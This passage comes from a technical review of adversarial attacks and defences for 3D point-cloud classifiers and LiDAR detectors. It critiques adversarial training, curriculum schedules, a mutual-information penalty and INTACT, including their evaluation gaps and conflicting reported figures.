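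| CurveNet | 66.2% | 71.5% | 74.1% |
| PointMLP | 42.9% | 56.6% | 72.6% |

Training with MAPR took 2 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary training and about half as long as adversarial training. Clean accuracy barely changed on ModelNet40. On ScanObjectNN, it rose for four networks but fell from 79.5% to 74.6% for PointNet++.

The comparison with adversarial training is less favourable to MAPR than it seems. The training used an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.05. If this applies to the whole cloud, as such limits usually do, a typical point moved by only about a thousandth of the object's radius, whereas Sun and colleagues allowed every coordinate to move by 0.05. Even the mild version helped DGCNN by 20 percentage points, more than any other model, although Sun and colleagues had expected neighbour searches to hinder such training.

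The averages also hide how poorly the networks did against the hardest attacks. Removing 100 of the 2,048 points hardly affected any network, which raises every average. Under PGD with a limit on each coordinate, the networks with MAPR kept only 6% to 26% accuracy on ScanObjectNN. MAPR's effect varied widely against the attack that adds points. It raised PointMLP's accuracy from 6.3% to 84.4% on ModelNet40 but lowered DGCNN's from 32.1% to 7.5% on ScanObjectNN.

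Alonso and colleagues describe no adaptive attack, and their results suggest that one could do more damage than the attacks they tested. On ModelNet40, an attack built on other networks did more damage than white-box PGD to all five MAPR networks. PGD has full access to the network it attacks, so it should do at least as well under the same limit. The transferred attack was stronger than PGD on only three of the five ordinary networks. MAPR may therefore partly hide the gradient, perhaps because the added numbers depend on which points are neighbours.

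### LiDAR detectors

Chandorkar and colleagues, whose newer detectors proved no more robust than the older ones, call for rethinking how researchers train them.

The 2022 study of LiDAR detectors tried adversarial training on eight models with KITTI. To save time, each training attack took a single step, with shifts of up to 5 centimetres. The test used PGD with 40 steps and up to 10 centimetres. The table shows mAP for six of the eight:

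| Detector | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 64.7 | 4.9 | 47.2 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 70.9 | 10.5 | 38.4 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 69.9 | 13.6 | 34.7 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 73.3 | 35.4 | 60.5 |
| SECOND | 69.6 | 65.6 | 49.3 | 85.0 |
| PDV | 75.9 | 71.7 | 46.8 | 87.6 |

For the first three, adversarial training brought a large improvement and lowered clean mAP by about two points. The results for SECOND and PDV are not reliable evidence of robustness, because both detectors scored far higher under attack than on clean scans. The attack computes its shifts from the true boxes, so the shifts may reveal where the boxes are, and a detector trained on them can learn to use that information. Researchers have seen this effect with images and call it label leaking.

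PGD was also an unreliable test for voxel detectors. When the team sorted the shifted points into voxels again, an attack with a 7-centimetre limit slightly raised SECOND's mAP. The team had to reverse the direction of the shifts to lower it.

To reduce the drop in clean accuracy, the study gives more weight to whichever training loss is currently higher, on clean scans or on attacked scans. Averaged over the eight detectors, this eliminated the drop in clean mAP, but PointPillars, PointRCNN and 3DSSD scored two to three points lower under attack than without the reweighting.

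Training on other edits worked less well. Training PointPillars on an attack that deleted 2% of the points raised its mAP under that attack only from 43.8 to 45.9. Training on added points cut the clean mAP of PointRCNN and 3DSSD, which work directly on points, by about half, to 36.9 and 36.0. Their mAP under attack also fell.

The study trained separately for each kind of edit and doesn't report whether a detector trained on shifted points resists added or deleted ones. Its edits were also much smaller than the changes a laser can cause in a real sensor's data. Training with 2% of the points removed doesn't cover a jammed window in which 90% are missing.

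## Does curriculum training help?

Curriculum training can keep adversarial training from failing when the attacks are strong, but in the best-controlled image experiments it added almost no robustness. On point clouds, one research group reports large gains, but its experiments don't isolate the effect of the curriculum, and the attacks it used appear to be weak.

Curriculum learning means training a model on easy examples first and harder ones later. Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2009 for ordinary training, where it can speed up learning. In adversarial training, the examples can stay the same while the attack gets stronger, for instance by taking more PGD steps or allowing larger perturbations.

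### Why strong attacks can come too early

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a model that has a single weight $\theta$, one input $x = 1$ and the loss $\log(1 + e^{\theta x})$. Without an attack, making $\theta$ more negative always lowers the loss. The same is true if an attacker can move $x$ by up to 0.6, because $x$ stays positive. But if the attacker can move $x$ by up to 1.2, they can push it to −0.2, where a negative $\theta$ raises the loss. The best choice is then $\theta = 0$, which makes the model ignore its input.

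Liu and colleagues proved that every linear classifier has this problem once the budget is large enough. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but their experiments on CIFAR-10 images showed a similar effect. With a large budget, the gradients in the first 2,000 updates were small and the parameters stayed close to their random starting values. Some trained networks gave the same answer for every image. Raising the budget gradually from zero avoids this. For ResNet18, such a warm-up lowered the error rate under a strong gradient attack from 57.3% to 55.7%.

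A strong attack can also push an example so far past the decision boundary that it lands among examples of another class. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the example, or a few steps later. As the network improves, fooling it takes more steps, so the attacks get stronger without a fixed schedule. With the usual budget on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.3%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD rose only from 45.8% to 46.1%.

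Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, control the strength of the attack more directly. They estimate how much more an attacker could gain from the unused part of the budget:

$$c(x') = \epsilon \, \|\nabla L(x')\|_1 - (x' - x) \cdot \nabla L(x')$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. For the attack on the toy bottle with $\epsilon = 0.18$, $c$ is 0.43 at the start, 0.19 after one step and zero after two, when every coordinate that matters has reached its limit. Wang and colleagues stop each attack once $c$ falls to a threshold. They set this threshold high early in training, then lower it until it reaches zero at epoch 100 of 120.

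### What the image experiments found

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, used the number of PGD steps as the measure of difficulty. Training starts without an attack, and the attack gains a step whenever accuracy hasn't improved for ten epochs. Cai and colleagues report that their full method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 45.4% to 65.9%, counting an image as correct only if none of their attacks fooled the network. Their own breakdown for ResNet-50 shows that the curriculum wasn't enough:

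| Training | Accuracy under the worst attack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.4% |
| Curriculum alone | 41.1% |
| Curriculum, with weaker attacks mixed in | 2.9% |
| Curriculum, with rounded pixel values | 62.8% |
| Curriculum, mixing and rounding | 65.9% |

With the curriculum alone, the network lost its resistance to weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. Mixing the weaker attacks back in fixed this, but the network failed against attacks with more steps than those used in training. The large gain appeared only when Cai and colleagues rounded every pixel value to one of 16 levels. Rounding also gives an attacker poor gradients, because most tiny shifts don't change the rounded value, so part of the gain may not be real robustness.

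Wang and colleagues tested a curriculum of increasing PGD steps on a larger network. The network trained this way was 46.1% accurate under 20-step PGD and 42.3% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, another strong gradient method, compared with 45.8% and 46.8% for ordinary adversarial training. Their own schedule did slightly better than ordinary training on both attacks, at 48.7% and 47.3%.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful check, comparing schedules with all other settings fixed. Ordinary adversarial training reached 48.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks. Raising the perturbation budget gradually over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs gave between 48.2% and 48.5%. Stopping attacks early during training raised clean accuracy by three to four percentage points but lowered accuracy under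 AutoAttack to between 46.0% and 46.6%.

Pang and colleagues also found that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small, can lower robust accuracy by more than seven percentage points. A new method's gain of two or three points may therefore come from its settings.

A gradual start may still help when the final budget is large. For this reason, *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), which attacks some images with larger budgets than others, halves the usual budget for the first epochs of training.

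### Penalising information about the attack

Darabi and colleagues, whose attack-surface claim prompted the earlier tests of dimension and sparsity, applied curriculum training to point clouds. Their method adds a penalty to adversarial training and uses a curriculum to introduce both gradually.

The penalty is based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose an attacker uses two perturbations equally often. If one always makes the network answer "chair" and the other "sofa", the answer reveals which perturbation the attacker used, and the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If both lead to the same mix of answers, it is zero. For a perturbation $\rho$ and the network's output $y'$ on the attacked shape $X' = X + \rho$, the basic objective is

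$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(h_\theta(X'), y) + \lambda \, I(\rho; y')\big]$$

where $h_\theta$ is the network and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. To simplify training, Darabi and colleagues perturb only the points with the largest gradients.

Their argument for the penalty starts from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\delta] \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(\rho; y')}$$

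Here $\delta$ is the distance between two distributions of answers, one for a particular perturbation and one averaged over all perturbations. It ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Mutual information of 0.02, for example, limits the average distance to 0.1. This part is correct. Darabi and colleagues then say that a perturbation can't raise the error rate by more than $\delta$, and conclude that lowering the mutual information must reduce the damage from attacks.

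That step fails because $\delta$ doesn't compare attacked answers with clean ones. If an attacker always uses the same perturbation, the average over perturbations is that perturbation's distribution. Both $\delta$ and the mutual information are then zero, so the bound implies that the error rate won't rise, even though that one perturbation could make the network misclassify every shape.

Counting "no attack" as one of the perturbations doesn't repair the proof. Suppose half the shapes are bottles and half are bowls, and the attacker either does nothing or uses a perturbation that makes the network swap the two labels. Half the answers are "bottle" in both cases, so the mutual information is still zero, but the attack raises the error rate from 0% to 100%.

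A robust network can also have high mutual information between the perturbation and its predictions. An attack on a chair usually looks different from an attack on a sofa, so the perturbation may reveal the class. If the network still classifies every shape correctly, its predictions will then be strongly correlated with the perturbation. With 40 equally common classes, the mutual information could reach its maximum of 3.7 nats, and the penalty would be at its highest even though every prediction was correct.

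The penalty may still help in practice by making the network less sensitive to its input, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Estimating the information with a network

Mutual information is hard to calculate for thousands of coordinates, so Darabi and colleagues use an existing method called MINE. It trains a second network $T$ to give high scores to real pairs of input and output and low scores to shuffled pairs. The estimate is

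$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

The closer $T$ comes to the best possible scoring function, the closer the estimate comes to the true value.

To separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the shape, they borrow an approximation from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*:

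$$I(X'; y') \approx I(X; y') + I(\rho; y')$$

The exact formula also subtracts the information that the shape, the perturbation and the output share, which Zhou and colleagues assume is small. But if the attack calculates $\rho$ from the shape, as gradient attacks do, the perturbation adds no information about the output beyond what the shape already provides. The shared term then equals $I(\rho; y')$, so in the exact formula it cancels the part that the approximation keeps. A random starting point weakens this dependence on the shape. The estimator also receives the whole attacked shape, not the perturbation alone, so it is unclear what quantity the training reduces.

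Zhou and colleagues tested their method on images, and training also increased how much information the output carries about the clean image. Darabi and colleagues estimate this quantity for shapes but don't reward it in their final loss.

### A curriculum that sets its own pace

Adding the penalty to adversarial training caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier. Darabi and colleagues say this happens because a network has to respond to its input to classify well, but the penalty makes it respond less.

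They therefore added a small network, the curriculum advisor, which decides how much weight the adversarial part of the loss receives. The advisor looks at the mean, variance, skewness and entropy of the information estimates, and at how many of them are low. It then outputs a pacing value $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The full loss is

$$L(h_\theta(X), y) + \eta(t)\Big[\max_{\rho \in S} L(h_\theta(X'), y) + \lambda I(\rho; y')\Big] + R$$

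where $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations. The last term, $R$, rewards variety in the information estimates, so that the network doesn't overfit to one kind of difficult case.

The maximum in this formula is the same worst-case search as in ordinary adversarial training. The final loss still requires that search, although Darabi and colleagues say their approach "eliminates the need for explicitly searching adversarial examples". The two information estimators and the advisor add further work.

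The formula also wrongly rewards the advisor for switching the adversarial part off, which is the easiest way to lower the loss. Training adjusts the advisor to minimize the total loss, and $\eta$ multiplies a quantity that is normally positive. If the clean loss is 0.5 and the expression in brackets is 2.3, the first two terms add up to 2.8 at $\eta = 1$ and 0.5 at $\eta = 0$. The paper describes nothing that prevents the advisor from setting $\eta$ to 0. The reported gains suggest that this didn't happen, so the actual training probably includes a safeguard that the formula leaves out.

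### What the curriculum added for detectors

Darabi and colleagues tested the detectors PointPillars, SECOND and TED on KITTI. To see what each part contributes, they added the parts one at a time. The table shows the average precision of PointPillars for cars:

| Training | Clean | Points added | Points deleted | Iterative gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.31 | 66.50 | 56.61 | 51.71 |
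| Adversarial | 79.02 | 68.84 | 60.64 | 59.53 |
| Adversarial, with information penalty | 79.12 | 70.55 | 65.07 | 64.50 |
| Adversarial, with penalty and curriculum | 78.78 | 76.91 | 74.11 | 76.96 |

Under the gradient attack, the curriculum accounts for 12.5 of the 25.3 points gained, more than adversarial training (7.8) or the penalty (5.0). The score for TED, the newest of the three detectors, rises from 76.14 to 78.38 with adversarial training, to 82.86 when the penalty is added, and to 87.15 with the curriculum. The curriculum adds only 4.3 points for TED, about the same as the penalty.

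No row has the curriculum without the penalty, so the curriculum might help adversarial training in general, or it might only repair the forgetting that the penalty causes. In that case, a simpler method without either could do just as well. The last row also adds the variety term $R$, so the 12.5 points don't come from pacing alone.

Adversarial training helped unusually little in this experiment, recovering 7.8 of the 25.6 points that PointPillars lost to the attack. In the 2022 study of LiDAR detectors, it recovered 42 of 62 points of mAP under a much more damaging PGD attack. The two attacks differ, but if the adversarial training baseline was poorly tuned, anything added to it would look better.

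The final score under attack is less than two points below the clean score. This would be impressive against a strong attack, but Darabi and colleagues don't state how far the attacks could move points in the cloud or how many they could add or delete.

### Small gains over hybrid training on ModelNet40

For classifiers, Darabi and colleagues compare their method with hybrid training, in which Ji and colleagues trained on added, removed and shifted points together. Averaged over eleven attacks, the accuracies are:

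| Network | No defence | Hybrid training | Darabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 58.2% | 74.1% | 77.3% |
| PointNet++ | 59.4% | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| DGCNN | 67.9% | 81.1% | 83.5% |
| PointConv | 63.3% | 78.0% | 80.8% |
| PointTransformer | 74.1% | 84.6% | 87.4% |

The new method improves on hybrid training by two to three percentage points. It did better in 52 of the 55 combinations of network and attack, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but different training settings could also produce an advantage that consistent. Two of the three exceptions involve the L3A attack. In one of them, PointNet reached 48.83% with the new method and 50.28% with hybrid training.

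Some of the attacks hardly worked. In eight of the 55 combinations, the defended network was more accurate on attacked shapes than on clean ones. PointTransformer, for instance, scored 94.07% under the iterative gradient attack and 93.63% without an attack. A working white-box attack shouldn't raise accuracy, because an attacker with full access could leave a shape unchanged if every change helped the network.

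This is probably because these weren't white-box attacks on the defended networks. The PointNet figures for no defence and for hybrid training match those of Ji and colleagues, who built their attacks on a separate PointNet without knowledge of the defence. Darabi and colleagues probably used the same attacks.

They report no adaptive attack, although one would be easy to run. The estimators and the advisor are needed only during training, so the trained classifier is an ordinary network with no input filter. PGD with a few hundred steps and a limit of 0.05 per coordinate would allow a direct comparison with the 47.0% that Sun and colleagues reached with DeepSym. A black-box attack should accompany it, because a penalty that makes a network less sensitive to its input might also hide the gradients that PGD needs.

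### INTACT: more noise on fewer points

*INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a second curriculum method from the same group. The method first trains a teacher network on many small classification tasks, each with different objects and noise. This is a form of meta-learning, which prepares a network to adapt quickly to new conditions. The gradients of the teacher's output then give a saliency map of the points that matter most to its answer.

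A student network trains on shapes with some of these important points removed and random noise added to others. At first, the noise is weak and affects up to 90% of the points, ranked by saliency. Over time, this share falls to about 50%, while the standard deviation of the noise rises. The total squared displacement depends on the share of points times the variance, so it grows only if the standard deviation rises by more than a third. Another network, the discriminator, is trained to find changes that increase the student's loss. An extra loss term keeps the student's gradients close to the teacher's.

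The method builds on an image defence, *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021), whose curriculum also uses a teacher's saliency map and narrows it to fewer pixels at each stage. That defence reached 58.0% on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step PGD attack. INTACT's tests include no such attack. They delete half of the points or add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so they measure resistance to corruption:

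| Test | Undamaged | Damaged, ordinary training | Damaged, curriculum | Damaged, curriculum and teacher stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, KITTI cars, half the points | 77.3 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 75.8 |
| PointPillars, KITTI cars, noise | 77.3 | 50.9 | 67.2 | 73.0 |
| PointNet, ModelNet40, half the points | 90.4 | 58.8 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| PointNet, ModelNet40, noise | 90.4 | 65.4 | 77.5 | 82.6 |
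| Point Transformer, ModelNet40, noise | 93.8 | 81.8 | 90.7 | 92.1 |

Most of the improvement came before the teacher stage. But the curriculum rows don't show that increasing the damage gradually helps, because no network trained on the same damage at a constant strength. Any network trained on missing points and noise should cope better with them later. According to the abstract, INTACT outperforms standard adversarial training, but none of the result tables includes standard adversarial training.

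PointNet's baseline result is also odd. In Qi and colleagues' test, deleting half of each shape's points lowered PointNet's accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points, but here it fell by 31.6. Either this PointNet's ordinary training was poor, or this test removed the more important points.

Several of the published numbers conflict:

- The abstract gives the gains in tracking accuracy on KITTI as 9.6% with half the points and 12.4% with noise. Its own before-and-after figures, 64.1 to 75.1 and 52.5 to 73.7, are gains of 11.0 and 21.2 points, or 17% and 40% in relative terms.
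- The three scores for SECOND on KITTI with noise (57.3, 42.1 and 20.7) are identical to those for PointPillars on a different data set with half the points missing. This looks like a copying error, and it affects the paper's conclusion that SECOND benefits most.
- The undefended scores for PointPillars and SECOND with half the points are almost the same as those under the deletion attack in the group's 2024 paper, so it is unclear whether they describe random loss or an attack.

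No one appears to have tested either method independently. Later work on point clouds has kept parts of the approach without the curriculum. For example, *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* uses Shapley values, which divide credit for an answer among the inputs, to measure how strongly a network relies on particular features of a shape.
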